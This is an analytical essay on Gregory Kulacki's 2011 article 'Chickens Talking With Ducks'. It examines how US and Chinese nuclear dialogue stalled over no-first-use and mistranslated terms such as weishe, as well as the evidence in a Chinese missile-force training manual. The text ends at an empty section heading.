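# Gregory Kulacki's "Chickens Talking With Ducks" and the US–Chinese nuclear dialogue

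## What is the article, and what deadlock was it written to explain?

*Chickens Talking With Ducks*, by Gregory Kulacki, is an article about talks between the United States and China on their nuclear weapons. *Arms Control Today*, the magazine of the Arms Control Association in Washington, published it in October 2011. Kulacki thought the talks were "going nowhere", perhaps because the two sides were talking past each other, like the chickens and ducks of a Chinese saying (鸡同鸭讲) about people who talk without understanding each other. Some Americans also suspected that Chinese diplomats described one nuclear policy abroad while Chinese missile officers trained for another. Kulacki, who had read a classified textbook for those officers, argued that China had only one policy.

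When he wrote the article, Kulacki managed the China project of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a US research and advocacy group. His staff profile there, *Gregory Kulacki*, lists a doctorate in political theory from the University of Maryland, graduate study at Fudan University in Shanghai and fluent Mandarin. He joined the group in 2002 and is now its East Asia director. Lawfare's contributor page, *Gregory Kulacki*, credits him with more than 20 years of living and working in China and calls him an expert on cross-cultural communication, which may help explain why he found a communication problem. He also had a position on nuclear weapons. The staff profile describes his work as support for people seeking security that does not rest on nuclear threats, and in the article he asks Americans to take seriously a Chinese promise that most US officials dismissed.

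Li Bin, a Chinese arms control scholar who took part in some of the talks, writes in *Promoting Effective China-U.S. Strategic Nuclear Dialogue* (2011) that the two countries had been discussing strategic nuclear matters at various levels since the late 1980s. Diplomats call official talks Track 1 and talks among non-officials Track 2. Much of the US–Chinese discussion fell in between, at Track 1.5. One such series began in 2004. Pacific Forum (2024), the think tank that ran it for most of its existence, describes the participants as think-tank experts, retired officers, and serving officials and soldiers who came in a private capacity. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the Pentagon, paid for almost all of the series.

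These meetings continued, with one in Beijing in November 2011, a month after Kulacki's article appeared. Cossa, Glosserman and Pottinger (2011) called their conference report *Progress Despite Disagreements*. The deadlock Kulacki described was therefore over substance, and not all the participants would have put it as bleakly as he did.

### Threats and promises

In American usage, deterrence means using a threat to stop an adversary from doing something. The economist Thomas Schelling called a threat "compellence" if it is meant to make an adversary do something or undo something already done. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, he illustrates the difference with two cars. A driver who parks across a road deters the next car from coming through and need do nothing more, because the other driver must then decide whether to crash. If the second driver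 instead threatens to ram the parked car unless it moves, that is compellence. It is harder because the second driver must build up so much speed that only the parked driver can prevent the collision. A compellent threat also needs a deadline, which a deterrent threat does not.

Schelling noted that "coercion" covers both deterrence and compellence, but not all American writers use the word that way. *A mom's guide to coercion and deterrence* (Ashford and Borghard, 2021) uses it only for compellence. English speakers had not agreed on what these words meant before anyone tried to translate them into Chinese.

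Nuclear deterrence depends on the threat to retaliate, and a country can retaliate only if some of its weapons survive the opening attack. A disarming first strike is an attack meant to destroy the other side's nuclear forces before it can use them. A country with a small arsenal, such as China in 2011, has more reason to worry about such a strike because large arsenals are harder to disarm.

A state's declaratory policy is what it says publicly about when it would use nuclear weapons. China has said since its first nuclear test in 1964 that it will never be the first to use them in a conflict, a promise known as no-first-use. The United States reserves the right to use them first.

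Schelling, though he was not writing about China, offers one reason a no-first-use promise might matter. A threat works only if an assurance comes with it, because "one more step and I shoot" does not deter someone who expects to be shot anyway. Similarly, a government that believes an attack is coming regardless has a reason to strike sooner. No-first-use is an assurance of this kind, but the pledge does not physically prevent a government from firing first.

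### Stuck on the first item

Declaratory policy was the first item on the agenda, and by Kulacki's account the two sides had not got past it in more than a decade of discussion. American analysts and military planners dismissed the Chinese pledge as naive or dishonest, and did not appear to respect anyone, American or Chinese, who believed in it. They therefore concluded that their Chinese counterparts either could not or would not tell them China's real policy.

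The Chinese participants could not understand why the United States, with its overwhelming superiority in conventional forces, would not make the same promise as a much weaker China. They saw American disbelief as a way of dodging this question, and attributed it to the arrogance of a dominant power that used nuclear threats to intimidate and contain them. Kulacki thought this reading was also mistaken.

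Some of the grievances on both sides had a basis in events. The 2002 US Nuclear Posture Review suggested that the United States might use nuclear weapons first in a war over Taiwan, and Kulacki reports that this made the Chinese missile forces more anxious about fighting such a war. Washington had also repeatedly declined Chinese requests to say that it was not seeking the ability to eliminate China's nuclear forces, according to James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment, in *The "Underground Great Wall"* (2011). The Americans remembered the Soviet Union's no-first-use pledge, which they had not trusted. A Chinese general, Zhu Chenghu, gave them a more recent reason for doubt in July 2005, when he warned journalists in Hong Kong that China would use nuclear weapons if it came under threat in a fight over Taiwan.

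Kulacki's description of the two camps draws on published work by participants from each. For the Chinese view he cites an article that Li wrote with Nie Hongyi, and for American doubts a 2001 paper by Brad Roberts, who later served in the Obama administration's Defense Department. The article's notes record conversations with Chinese officials and participants in 2010 and 2011, but none with Americans. So although Kulacki is American and was well placed to judge, his account of what Americans privately thought of the pledge is an outsider's interpretation.

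### Whom China should send

American analysts who doubted that Chinese officials were telling the truth searched Chinese military texts for writers who shared their own view of no-first-use, and some believed they had found them in the Second Artillery. This branch of China's military, now called the Rocket Force, operated its land-based nuclear and conventional missiles. Obama administration officials pressed to meet the branch's leaders, expecting them, Kulacki wrote, to speak "with a different and more authoritative voice" than the officials China had been sending.

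Chinese officials went further when they spoke to Kulacki in Beijing in March 2011, according to an endnote in the article. They complained that the administration was preventing US officials from joining future semi-official talks, which such officials had regularly attended before. They also said that Washington had rejected official talks led by the Chinese Foreign Ministry and insisted on the Second Artillery instead. This is one side's account, and Kulacki does not name the officials or report an American reply.

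The Carnegie Endowment's summary of an October 2011 discussion between Kulacki and Li supports part of this. It records that US officials wanted more frequent and direct contact between the Pentagon and the Second Artillery, and that the Second Artillery was reluctant. Li said its officers had military rather than scientific expertise and very little experience of talking about nuclear policy, so they lacked the confidence to discuss it with foreigners. He thought Track 1.5 meetings would be a good place for them to learn, and that foreign pressure would not persuade them to take part. Neither the summary nor Li's explanation supports the complaint that Washington was keeping its own officials away.

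In the American account, China was to blame for the deadlock. Roberts, by then out of government, criticised China at a public event in August 2013 for refusing an official dialogue on nuclear strategy. He said the administration had offered to discuss "strategic stability" without specifying what that would require. Kulacki (2013) replied in *U.S. Shares Responsibility for Lack of Dialog with China on Nuclear Weapons* that the offer carried a hidden condition. The United States would not base talks on mutual vulnerability, the admission that neither country could escape being exposed to the other's nuclear weapons. In his view, that amounted to asking China to give up the value of its deterrent before talks began. Still, American frustration was real and lasting. CGSR, a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, lists China's failure to agree to an official dialogue among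 the reasons the Pentagon agency eventually stopped funding the semi-official one.

There was also some evidence about what the Second Artillery would say if asked. In 2005 its commander, General Jing Zhiyuan, received Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld, the first foreigner ever admitted to its headquarters. Two US officials who took part in the meeting told the Associated Press that Jing said China would not be the first to use nuclear weapons. The Americans would later ask for Jing, but he had already given them the same answer as the diplomats, and they had not believed him either. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *China—No First Use*, US defence officials who were with Rumsfeld took the statement for damage control after Zhu's remarks three months earlier. They may have been right about the motive. But the episode makes it doubtful that talking to a general instead of diplomats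 would have settled anything, because a general who repeated the official line would have seemed evasive.

### Karber's 3,500 warheads

Kulacki believed that stalled talks also did damage outside the conference room. His example was a lecture that Phillip Karber, a Georgetown University professor and former Pentagon official, gave in Washington in late September 2011. Karber's students had spent years collecting Chinese material on the tunnels in which China hides its missiles, a network that China had said was about 5,000 kilometres long. One of Karber's slides attributed a figure of 3,500 nuclear warheads to "Chinese statements". The Union of Concerned Scientists estimated at the time that China had made between 200 and 300.

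In *Nuclear Quacks and Clucks*, a blog post of 14 October, Kulacki (2011) looked up the sources at the bottom of the slide. They were personal blog entries, and none supported the number. In the most detailed, written in 2007, a Chinese student abroad asked readers whether the total could really be 2,350.

He then went to Hong Kong to find out where the bloggers had got their figure. *The Sources of Karber's Sources* (Kulacki 2011) reports that they were repeating a September 1995 article in *The Trend*, a Hong Kong magazine hostile to the Chinese Communist Party, whose author used the pen name "Counter Left". The article closely resembled one that Bradley Hahn, a US naval officer, had published in a British journal in 1986. Hahn divided China's arsenal into about 44 per cent bombs, 34 per cent strategic missiles, 20 per cent tactical missiles and 2 per cent mines. The corresponding figures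 in *The Trend* were 40, 34, 25 and 1 per cent. Kulacki offered borrowing as one possible explanation but did not claim to have proved it. If he was right, an American's estimate had been repeated in Hong Kong and on the Chinese internet, then taken in the United States for a Chinese statement.

Karber defended himself by saying the 2,350 figure had reportedly come from a leaked Chinese military document. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar who worked on the search with Kulacki, disputed this in Arms Control Wonk's *Collected Thoughts on Phil Karber* (2011). He wrote that *The Trend* cited no such document and that a mathematics professor had introduced the error when summarising the article on an internet bulletin board. Kulacki, however, wrote in his own post that the magazine did claim a leak.

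The physical evidence also weighed against the large numbers. In *No, China Does Not Have 3,000 Nuclear Weapons*, Kristensen (2011) calculated that 3,000 thermonuclear warheads would take 9 to 12 tons of weapon-grade plutonium, when China had roughly 1.8 tons left. He put the arsenal at about 240. In WHQR's *Team Ignites Debate Over China's Nuclear Tunnels* (2011), Karber told a radio interviewer that he did not know, or claim to know, how many warheads China had. He also objected, fairly, that the low estimates assumed China had made no new weapons material since 1991, but this did not make the sources on his slide more reliable.

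Kulacki concluded from the affair that without credible information and discussion, "nonsense fills the void." The episode only partly supports this. Library work and arithmetic about plutonium refuted the figure, and a more active dialogue would not necessarily have produced a warhead count, since China kept that secret from everyone. Karber wanted the same remedy as Kulacki, his critic. He told the interviewer that Americans should engage the Chinese and try to get them to be more explicit.

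### Two separate claims

The article mixes two arguments that need different evidence. The first is about miscommunication. Kulacki held that the two sides attached different meanings to basic words and ideas, and so misread each other's motives. In his account, even a joint glossary of about 1,000 terms left some key concepts unsettled. Testing this argument requires looking at the vocabulary and at what negotiators did once somebody had explained it to them.

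His other argument, which is about China alone, is that its missile forces trained under the policy the diplomats described. That policy was to keep a small arsenal off alert and launch it only after a nuclear attack. The relevant evidence is in Chinese military texts and the forces China went on to build.

Kulacki needed both claims because he wanted to persuade Americans that their suspicion of a secret policy came from misreading. But either claim could be true without the other. American officials might accept that Chinese missile officers train only to retaliate, fully understand the pledge, and still doubt that China's leaders would keep it in a war they were losing. And if China did have a secret policy, its diplomats and their American counterparts could still misunderstand each other over the Chinese word for deterrence.

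## Which words and ideas did the two sides understand differently?

American and Chinese scientists began trying to resolve differences in vocabulary five years before Kulacki's article. An arms control committee of the US National Academy of Sciences and the Chinese Scientists Group on Arms Control had been meeting for almost 20 years. Although they had interpreters and bilingual members, they kept finding that the two sides gave the same term different meanings. They took up the idea of a joint glossary in April 2006. The Chinese group drew up the first list of terms, and the two sides settled the text in November 2007. The National Academy of Sciences' *English-Chinese, Chinese-English Nuclear Security Glossary* came out in 2008.

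Most of the glossary's terms are plain pairs, such as "chain reaction" and its Chinese equivalent, which needed no explanation. Others carry a definition that both sides accepted, because a term with one meaning in one language could have several in the other. For the rest, such as "active defense", the scientists listed different meanings side by side. In Chinese strategy, active defense includes "striking only after the enemy has struck". In American usage, it means limited attacks and counterattacks to keep an enemy out of a contested area, and in missile defense it means shooting down missiles. Someone who knew only the American meaning could mistake a Chinese statement about active defense for a plan to attack. Kulacki reports that some US analysts did interpret the term as an intention to strike first.

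One of the hardest terms was "assassin's mace" (*shashoujian*). According to Physics Today's *US, China settle on nuclear terms* (2009), American strategists use it to mean a Chinese plan to beat a stronger enemy with a sudden technological blow, particularly in a war over Taiwan. The Chinese scientists at first wanted to leave it out as American jargon, but agreed to include it after learning that Jiang Zemin, a former Chinese president, had used it in a speech. The agreed entry defines it as a metal weapon thrown unexpectedly at an opponent, and as a metaphor for a special skill used at a critical moment. It mentions neither Taiwan nor technology, so a Chinese reader could not learn from it what worried the Americans.

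### Limited deterrence

Kulacki considered "limited deterrence" the most important term the scientists failed to agree on. The glossary calls it a term that some scholars use and notes that "there is no consensus on the definition." In some descriptions, it requires being able to fight a nuclear war well enough to inflict costly damage at every stage of escalation, so that the enemy cannot win. In others, it refers to France's nuclear force. The scientists had less trouble with "minimum deterrence," which means threatening the lowest level of damage that will prevent an attack, with the fewest weapons possible.

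The difference mattered because some American analysts thought that Chinese diplomats described minimum deterrence while the Second Artillery was pursuing limited deterrence. As they used the terms, a minimum deterrent threatens retaliation against cities, leaders or the economy (countervalue targeting). A limited deterrent is for striking the enemy's forces (counterforce targeting), perhaps before the enemy has used nuclear weapons, so a country that wanted one could not sincerely promise no-first-use.

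The term came from Chinese military texts, not the US–Soviet talks. Alastair Iain Johnston, a Harvard scholar, found it in those texts and based an interpretation of Chinese policy on it in a 1995–96 article in *International Security*. A decade later he was one of five members of the American glossary team. The Chinese scientists told the Americans that the term appeared in some military texts but had no authority, and that the American definition did not describe China's policy.

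They may have been right, but they had not written the texts Johnston read. The Chinese team came from nuclear weapons institutes and the scientists' own group, and its member list includes nobody from the Second Artillery. The glossary entry for "maximum deterrence", an older term among Chinese military scholars for threatening a massive strike from a position of superiority, offers a small hint in their favour. It cites page 359 of a source that the scientists also cited, at page 360, for the French meaning of limited deterrence. Some Chinese writers may therefore have used these labels to sort nuclear powers by strength, without recommending that China move up the scale.

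Kulacki treats the missing definition as a failure. The glossary's preface says that people who cannot agree on a term should at least know how the other side uses it. The entry meets this lower standard because its readers will know to ask what a speaker means by the term.

The National Academy of Sciences glossary gives four definitions of "nuclear weapon" but none of "no-first-use of nuclear weapons", the subject on which the talks had stalled. It only pairs the phrase with a Chinese equivalent. A definition might have raised awkward questions, such as whether the pledge would still hold if conventional bombs destroyed Chinese nuclear missiles. But no definition would have persuaded Americans who did not believe the promise.

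### Weishe and ezhi

The Chinese word for deterrence caused more confusion, because Chinese speakers understood it differently from one another as well as from Americans. Chinese arms control experts use *weishe* (威慑) to mean deterrence, and the glossary translates it the same way. According to Kulacki, the missile forces use *weishe* for coercion and a different word, *ezhi*, for deterrence. The glossary also includes *ezhi*, but mainly in its term for "containment", the American policy of stopping Soviet expansion during the Cold War.

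| Chinese word | In the 2008 glossary | In the missile forces, according to Kulacki |
|---|---|---|
| *weishe* | deterrence | coercion |
| *ezhi* | containment | deterrence |

A translation can easily hide the difference. Suppose a missile officer writes that his brigade will carry out *weishe* in a crisis. A translator who relies on the glossary will write "deterrence", and an English reader will picture a defensive measure. If the officer then writes about *ezhi*, the translator may use "deterrence" again, which merges two Chinese ideas into one, or "containment", which makes the officer seem to have changed the subject. Always translating *weishe* as "coercion" would not help, because a diplomat explaining China's deterrent would then seem to be defending coercion.

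Americans and Soviets developed the language of nuclear strategy during their arms race, and Chinese arms controllers imported it to talk to foreigners. Li explains that China's weapons scientists began going to international meetings in the late 1980s and took their terms from Western literature and United Nations documents. The Second Artillery used native Chinese words, probably because its officers had much less contact with foreigners. Chinese participants told Kulacki that the two groups had never worked together on terminology.

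Kulacki also writes that the officers and civilian experts rarely if ever communicated. That is hard to reconcile with Li's description of the two groups meeting to prepare for each round of the Track 1.5 talks, which began in the late 1990s. Still, people can meet regularly without agreeing on what a word means, as the scientists who compiled the glossary had found. Kulacki argues more convincingly that two vocabularies do not prove the existence of two policies, though they do not prove that there was only one either.

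Li's article, published the same month as Kulacki's, confirmed that *weishe* means coercion to the military. Li extended the point from the missile forces to most of the People's Liberation Army, including its National Defense University and Academy of Military Science, and added that the Second Artillery did not fully accept the 2008 glossary. The two men knew each other's work, so the confirmation is not entirely independent, but Li is Chinese and hardly needed to rely on Kulacki for the word's meaning.

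### One word for both kinds of threat

Later research on Chinese military writing suggests the division is less clear. Rice's *Understanding Weishe* (Marine Corps University Press, 2025) quotes a Chinese passage that gives strategic *weishe* two functions, which amount to deterrence and compellence. Dean Cheng, an American specialist on the Chinese military, also holds that the word covers both. In the texts Rice used, *weishe* goes beyond threats, ranging from activities such as displaying weapons and holding exercises to limited strikes that serve as a warning.

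Whether this contradicts Kulacki depends on what "coercion" means. If it covers both deterrence and compellence, as it did for Schelling, the officers' *weishe* includes what the diplomats mean by it, and "deterrence" would be an incomplete translation but not a false one. If coercion means compellence alone, Rice's evidence counts against Kulacki. He does not define the word, though his heading, "'Deterrence' Versus 'Coercion'", suggests that the two exclude each other. His account of the textbook fits the broader meaning better. In it, China can prepare missiles for launch to make an enemy stop a conventional attack or, if the enemy has already used nuclear weapons, to show it that China can retaliate.

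Usage may also have changed. The textbook dates from 2004, while Rice relies largely on the 2013 and 2020 editions of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a general work on Chinese strategy, and on other military texts. Rice notes that Chinese strategists used various terms for similar things before *weishe* became the main one. Kulacki could have been right about the missile forces in 2004 even if his distinction does not fit well with what Chinese officers write today.

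The glossary distinguishes the two kinds of threat, broadly as Schelling did, and translates deterrence as *weishe* and compellence as *weibi*. But it has no entry for "coercion", the English word that Kulacki and Li both give for the military's *weishe*. If Rice is right, a Chinese officer who opened the glossary would have found *weishe* defined as half of what he meant by it. That could be one reason the Second Artillery did not fully accept the book, though Li does not give this reason.

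Four years later, in *Chinese Thinking On Nuclear Weapons*, Li (2015) no longer treated the matter as a difference between soldiers and scientists. He writes that *weishe* "actually means" coercion in Chinese, and that translating "deterrence" as *weishe* is not an error. He argues that the Chinese doubt anyone can separate deterrence from compellence in a small conflict, because it is often unclear who changed the status quo first. Suppose a country launches a conventional attack and then relies on its nuclear weapons to discourage a conventional counterattack. Taken alone, the second step looks like deterrence, because a threat has stopped the victim from acting. But over the whole episode, nuclear weapons have helped an aggressor get its way. Li accepts that the American distinction works for large, isolated conflicts, such as when a country's arsenal prevents a nuclear attack on it.

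An American could understand and even accept this argument without knowing Chinese. It also makes sense of the Chinese government's criticism of "nuclear deterrence based on first use of nuclear weapons", which otherwise sounds hypocritical from a country that has nuclear weapons. By Li's reasoning, a country that might answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons can use them to protect its own conventional aggression. A country that would use them only after a nuclear attack has much less scope to do so. For the Chinese, then, a promise of no first use is what makes a deterrent defensive. Americans generally regard nuclear deterrence as defensive already, so they have less reason to think the promise adds anything.

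Washington and Beijing disagree about what counts as changing the status quo over Taiwan, so each can call its own threats deterrence and the other's compellence. Clearer language would not resolve this disagreement.

### "Strategic" and other familiar words

Words that look easy to translate can mislead as well. In 2022 Xi Jinping, China's leader, told a Communist Party congress that the military should build a strong "strategic *weishe*" system, and a party document of July 2024 used similar wording. *How to Avoid Misunderstanding Chinese Nuclear Weapons Policy* (Kulacki 2024) describes a colleague who heard in English the document's sentence about accelerating the development of "strategic deterrent capabilities" and took it to mean nuclear weapons. Kulacki thought this highly unlikely. Americans often use "strategic" as a euphemism for "nuclear", but the Chinese military applies it to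 anything that might decide a conflict, including conventional missiles and cyber weapons.

Rice agrees with Kulacki that strategic *weishe* is a broad term. The 2020 *Science of Military Strategy* divides it into five domains: nuclear weapons, conventional forces, space, information and "People's War" (the mobilisation of the population). The colleague was therefore wrong to understand the phrase as only nuclear, but Rice also finds that in Chinese military theory nuclear weapons are almost a precondition for the other four domains.

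Kulacki argued in 2011 that *weishe* meant coercion to the missile forces. Yet he translates Xi's *weishe* as "deterrent", even though Xi was setting tasks for the military. Even he seems to have found the conventional English word hard to avoid. Rice leaves *weishe* untranslated.

Li also discusses the term "arms race", which Americans usually use to mean that two countries are arming out of fear of each other, while the Chinese use it to mean a contest for world domination. China's promise not to join an arms race therefore leaves it free to build more weapons if it thinks that its ability to retaliate is in danger. An American who had taken the promise to mean a permanently small arsenal would feel deceived. Another of Li's examples is "strategic stability", which Roberts said the Obama administration had offered to discuss. Many Chinese understood it as trust and respect between countries,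 while Americans were thinking about the structure of nuclear forces.

### Why transparency looked dangerous to China

Both sides understood "transparency" to mean disclosing information about nuclear forces, but they disagreed about whether disclosure would make war less likely.

Kulacki contrasts this with the talks between the United States and the Soviet Union. Each country assumed that the other would seek the ability to carry out a disarming first strike unless an agreement prevented it. Both believed that the uncertainties created by the resulting arms race could set off a nuclear war. They therefore negotiated verified limits on deployed weapons and defences. They argued fiercely about the details, but information about each other's forces reassured them both.

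China had no ability to disarm the United States, and Kulacki saw no evidence that it wanted one. China wanted assurances against an American first strike, including a conventional attack on its nuclear forces, while the United States wanted China to disclose more about its capabilities and intentions. But according to the textbook, China's missile forces aimed to keep the Americans uncertain and confused. An American president who knew more about the arsenal would face less uncertainty in attacking it, and might be more tempted to do so in a crisis.

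An invented example shows why the size of an arsenal matters here. Suppose China has 40 missiles, and an American attack has a 70 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average 12 missiles survive, and the chance that none survives is less than one in a million (0.7⁴⁰). Now suppose disclosures about where the missiles are hidden and how they move raise the chance of destroying each one to 95 per cent. On average only 2 survive, and the chance that none survives is about 13 per cent (0.95⁴⁰). If American missile defences had a 50 per cent chance of stopping each survivor, the chance that no missile got through would rise to about 36 per cent.

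A country with 400 missiles could lose the same amount of secrecy and still expect 20 to survive. Its chance of losing them all would be about one in a billion. The United States and the Soviet Union, with their large arsenals, could therefore safely be much more open than China.

The assumption of independent odds probably makes the small force look safer than it is. If American intelligence worked out how Chinese commanders choose hiding places, it would expose many missiles at once, making the loss of all of them more likely than these figures suggest. An attacker facing 40 missiles and no defences would still have an 87 per cent chance of leaving at least one. That risk would deter most leaders, though perhaps not one who was convinced that China was about to fire.

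In the example, the danger comes from disclosing where the missiles are. Publishing the total would do less harm, although it would help attackers know whether they had found every missile. Keeping the total secret also has a drawback, because it allows guesses as wild as Karber's 3,500 warheads. Kulacki's argument therefore gives China a good reason to hide its missiles, but a weaker reason to refuse to say how many it has.

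Chinese views on openness also varied. Li describes the traditional view that openness about intentions matters more than openness about capabilities, and that a small force needs more secrecy. By 2015 he saw China becoming more open, for instance by displaying weapons at parades, though it still had no system for regularly publishing nuclear information. In a Chinese newspaper in 2007, a participant from the Second Artillery had already called for more transparency about nuclear strategy and described excessive secrecy as a sign of weak self-confidence.

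In 2011 Li had also rejected the common American explanation that the Second Artillery avoided talks because it feared demands for transparency. He pointed out that China's weapons scientists worked on equally sensitive programmes and faced similar foreign pressure, yet had been talking to foreigners for more than 20 years.

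## Did China have one nuclear policy in 2011, and has it kept it?

Kulacki's case for a single Chinese policy rested almost entirely on one book, *The Science of Operations of the Second Artillery*, a training manual for the officers and soldiers who operate China's missiles. A committee of military educators wrote it as part of a series meant to standardise professional training, and authorised readers received it in 2004. It was classified "extremely secret", according to Kulacki's *China's Nuclear Threshold and No First-Use* (2014).

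Kulacki's descriptions of the book differ, even on basic facts. In the 2011 article he gives it 409 pages and names its editor as Yu Jixun. When Kulacki (2014) translated three of the pages, he gave the total as 405 and the editor as Yu Jin, and in 2024 he dated the book to 2003. The argument doesn't depend on these details, but few of his readers in 2011 could have looked them up. Kulacki saw the book because somebody gave him "the opportunity to review this text extensively", but he does not say who.

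A classified manual does have one advantage as evidence of when China would fire its missiles. Military instructors had little reason to mislead the soldiers who would fire them, whereas Chinese diplomats might have wanted to mislead Americans.

### Small, off alert and only for retaliation

The manual consistently describes China's arsenal as "very small" compared with those of its likely nuclear enemies. Its compilers expect China to lose much of the arsenal in an enemy first strike and then to retaliate several times with the rest, at moments the enemy cannot predict, to frighten the enemy into stopping. Kulacki inferred that China had sized its force to punish an attacker, not to destroy the attacker's remaining weapons, which a limited deterrent in the American sense would have to do.

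The list of targets fits this less well, since it includes command centres and military bases as well as political and economic centres. But an ordinary base is much easier to destroy than a missile silo. *Assuring Assured Retaliation* (Cunningham and Fravel 2015), a study of Chinese strategy by two political scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also describes China as historically targeting cities, industry and "soft" military sites.

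The evidence that China kept its weapons off alert is that the Second Artillery stored most warheads at bases some distance from the missile brigades, and separate teams inspected and installed them. Officers learned to install a warhead as late as possible before launch because of the radiation. Some launch sites had a limited number of warheads nearby, but a concentrated strike would have required deliveries from the warhead bases. The compilers accepted the delay because scattered weapons are harder to destroy. They wanted crews to respond quickly to orders, but thought choosing the right moment to strike mattered more than speed.

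Under the manual, the Second Artillery can launch a nuclear attack "only after the enemy has first attacked us with nuclear weapons", and only on orders from the leadership. Kulacki found no scenario in the manual in which China fired first. He added that the word "retaliatory" came before every mention of a Chinese nuclear strike, but in his own later translation "nuclear attack" appears several times without the adjective. The context usually makes clear that the attack would be retaliatory. In one sentence it does not, and much of the argument over a hidden Chinese policy depends on that sentence.

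### Lowering the threshold

The sentence belongs to a short section, on pages 294 to 296, about a war that China is losing. A stronger nuclear power is bombing important targets with conventional weapons, and China has no good way to resist. In Kulacki's translation, the section is called "Lowering the Nuclear Coercion Threshold (Adjusting Nuclear Policy)". It lists four situations in which the missile forces should start making nuclear threats, if the leadership orders them to:

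- The enemy threatens nuclear power plants with conventional attack.
- It threatens other targets on which many lives depend, such as large hydroelectric plants.
- It threatens heavy bombing of Beijing, other cities, or political and economic centres.
- China is losing a conventional war so badly that the nation's survival is in danger.

China would make the threats through the media, displays of force and launch exercises. At the extreme, it would announce which targets it intended to hit.

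On 5 January 2011 the Japanese news agency Kyodo News reported in *China military eyes preemptive nuclear attack in event of crisis* that, according to internal documents, the Chinese military "must carefully consider" a pre-emptive nuclear strike if the warnings failed. Akio Takahara, a Tokyo professor whom the agency consulted, thought this ran counter to President Hu Jintao's public pledge. Other news organisations repeated the story, and AFP presented a possible exception as a change of policy in its headline, *China shifting nuclear rules of engagement* (2011).

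Kulacki replied that the threshold was for making threats, not for using weapons. The translation of *weishe* matters here because Americans think of nuclear deterrence as operating all the time. To them, a "lower deterrence threshold" would suggest that China was readier to fire, while a "lower coercion threshold" suggests that it was readier to threaten. The section also seems to use *weishe* for both of Schelling's kinds of threat, since China would be trying to prevent an attack on its power plants in the first case and to stop a war already under way in the last.

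However, a mistranslation of *weishe* cannot explain the Kyodo story. Kyodo called the policy "Lowering the threshold of nuclear threats", which is close to Kulacki's own version. Its reporters suspected a first strike for a different reason. According to the manual, officers should leave themselves room for manoeuvre and, if threats do not stop the enemy, make sure that the situation "after switching to nuclear attack" favours China. At this point the enemy is still bombing but has used only conventional weapons, so the obvious reading is that China might use nuclear weapons first.

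The 2011 article leaves this line out and goes straight from the failure of the final threat to an instruction to complete preparations for a retaliatory attack. The fuller translation shows that this instruction comes from a separate point, which applies while the coercion continues. Kulacki was more careful by 2014, when he called the two paragraphs on room for manoeuvre the most ambiguous in the section and conceded that the first could mean a switch to nuclear attack.

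Kulacki still thought the whole procedure was a bluff, and he took "room for manoeuvre" to mean a way out of carrying out the threat. The end of the section deals with the danger that China's threats will provoke the enemy into a nuclear strike, and says the missile forces must be ready to retaliate. The next chapter repeats that China will fire only after a nuclear attack.

The repeated rule is weaker evidence than it looks, because a section about "adjusting nuclear policy" could be describing an exception to it. The manual's lack of instructions for firing first is more persuasive. It has a chapter on retaliatory nuclear operations, and officers would have needed similar instructions for a first strike if the Second Artillery had been training to start a nuclear war. Kulacki was therefore probably right about the training, though in 2011 he made the passage sound clearer than it is.

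The bluff would also conflict with China's declared policy. The 1964 pledge applies "at any time or under any circumstances", but the missile forces would announce on television and the internet that the policy had changed. Even if the government did not intend to fire, it would no longer be making the promise its diplomats had made.

Kulacki also acknowledges that the threat is not credible if China's no-first-use pledge is real. It might work anyway because Americans doubt the pledge and could not rule out an unauthorised or accidental launch in the confusion of a crisis. So the bluff depended partly on the American disbelief that he was trying to overcome. It also depended on surprise, but by 2014 several American university libraries had the book. Officials from China's nuclear weapons laboratory had told him two years earlier that the country's leaders were unlikely to approve the bluff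 even in a desperate situation.

### What one manual can prove

The most obvious objection to Kulacki's argument is that it relies on a single text most of his readers had not seen. That objection is weaker now. Scholars had already cited the manual before the Kyodo story, and his translation later let English readers check the disputed section. Other Chinese military works also support the rest of his case. Cunningham and Fravel looked at textbooks published between 1987 and 2013, including the manual, and found that they describe only one kind of nuclear campaign, a counterstrike after a nuclear attack. One of the other books, in an extract translated by the Union of Concerned Scientists (2015), gives the purpose of China's weapons as preventing enemies from using or threatening to use nuclear weapons against it.

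Not everyone who knew the manual agreed with Kulacki. Andrew Erickson, who had cited it in his own work, wrote a 2009 article in the *Journal of Strategic Studies* with Michael Chase and Christopher Yeaw. Kulacki considered it a newer version of Johnston's argument about limited deterrence. He also criticized an April 2011 paper by Michael Mazza and Dan Blumenthal, on what they called China's changing nuclear doctrine, as an example of American suspicions about a secret policy. If he was right about the manual, the officers who studied it were not learning a second policy. But these analysts were also asking how China's forces would change, and a 2004 manual was a poor guide to that.

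A training manual also cannot bind a country's leaders in a war, and this one repeatedly leaves nuclear policy to them. In Arms Control Wonk's *China and No First Use* (2011), Jeffrey Lewis thought that Kyodo had taken the text out of context. In the early 2000s, some Taiwanese and American strategists had discussed conventional strikes on targets such as the Three Gorges Dam, which infuriated the Chinese military. Lewis saw the manual as a product of the debate that followed. He believed that the no-first-use pledge constrained how China trained and equipped its missile forces, but he wrote that nobody could be confident an enraged Chinese leader would keep it if the United States destroyed the dam and drowned 20 million people.

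Cunningham and Fravel found something closer to a hidden policy. They drew on more than 60 articles from a Chinese military journal and on interviews in Beijing in 2014, though they could not interview planners or operators from the Second Artillery. They concluded that China had a strategy of "assured retaliation", in which enough of its weapons should survive a first strike to do unacceptable damage in return. However, China was allowing "limited ambiguity" about how it would respond if conventional weapons hit its nuclear forces. Some interviewees thought it might retaliate with nuclear weapons if such an attack spread radiation or destroyed its ability to strike back. They also indicated that the government had already decided how to respond and would not reveal the decision.

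If the interviewees were right, China had made an undisclosed decision about one hard case, which is still different from teaching missile officers a second doctrine while diplomats stated the first. The manual could not have settled whether that decision existed. Americans who suspected that China was keeping something back had some reason to, even if they were looking for it in the wrong place.

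Another dispute began in April 2013, when a Chinese defence white paper left out the pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. In a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment (2013), Acton pointed out that the 2008 white paper had included the pledge in a very similar passage on the Second Artillery, and he asked whether China was having second thoughts. Kulacki's organisation, the Union of Concerned Scientists, replied in *China Still Committed to No First Use of Nuclear Weapons* that a Chinese diplomat had repeated the pledge at the United Nations eight days before the white paper came out. Another official repeated it on 22 April. The omission remains odd, but China's declared policy had not changed.

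### The arsenal stops being small

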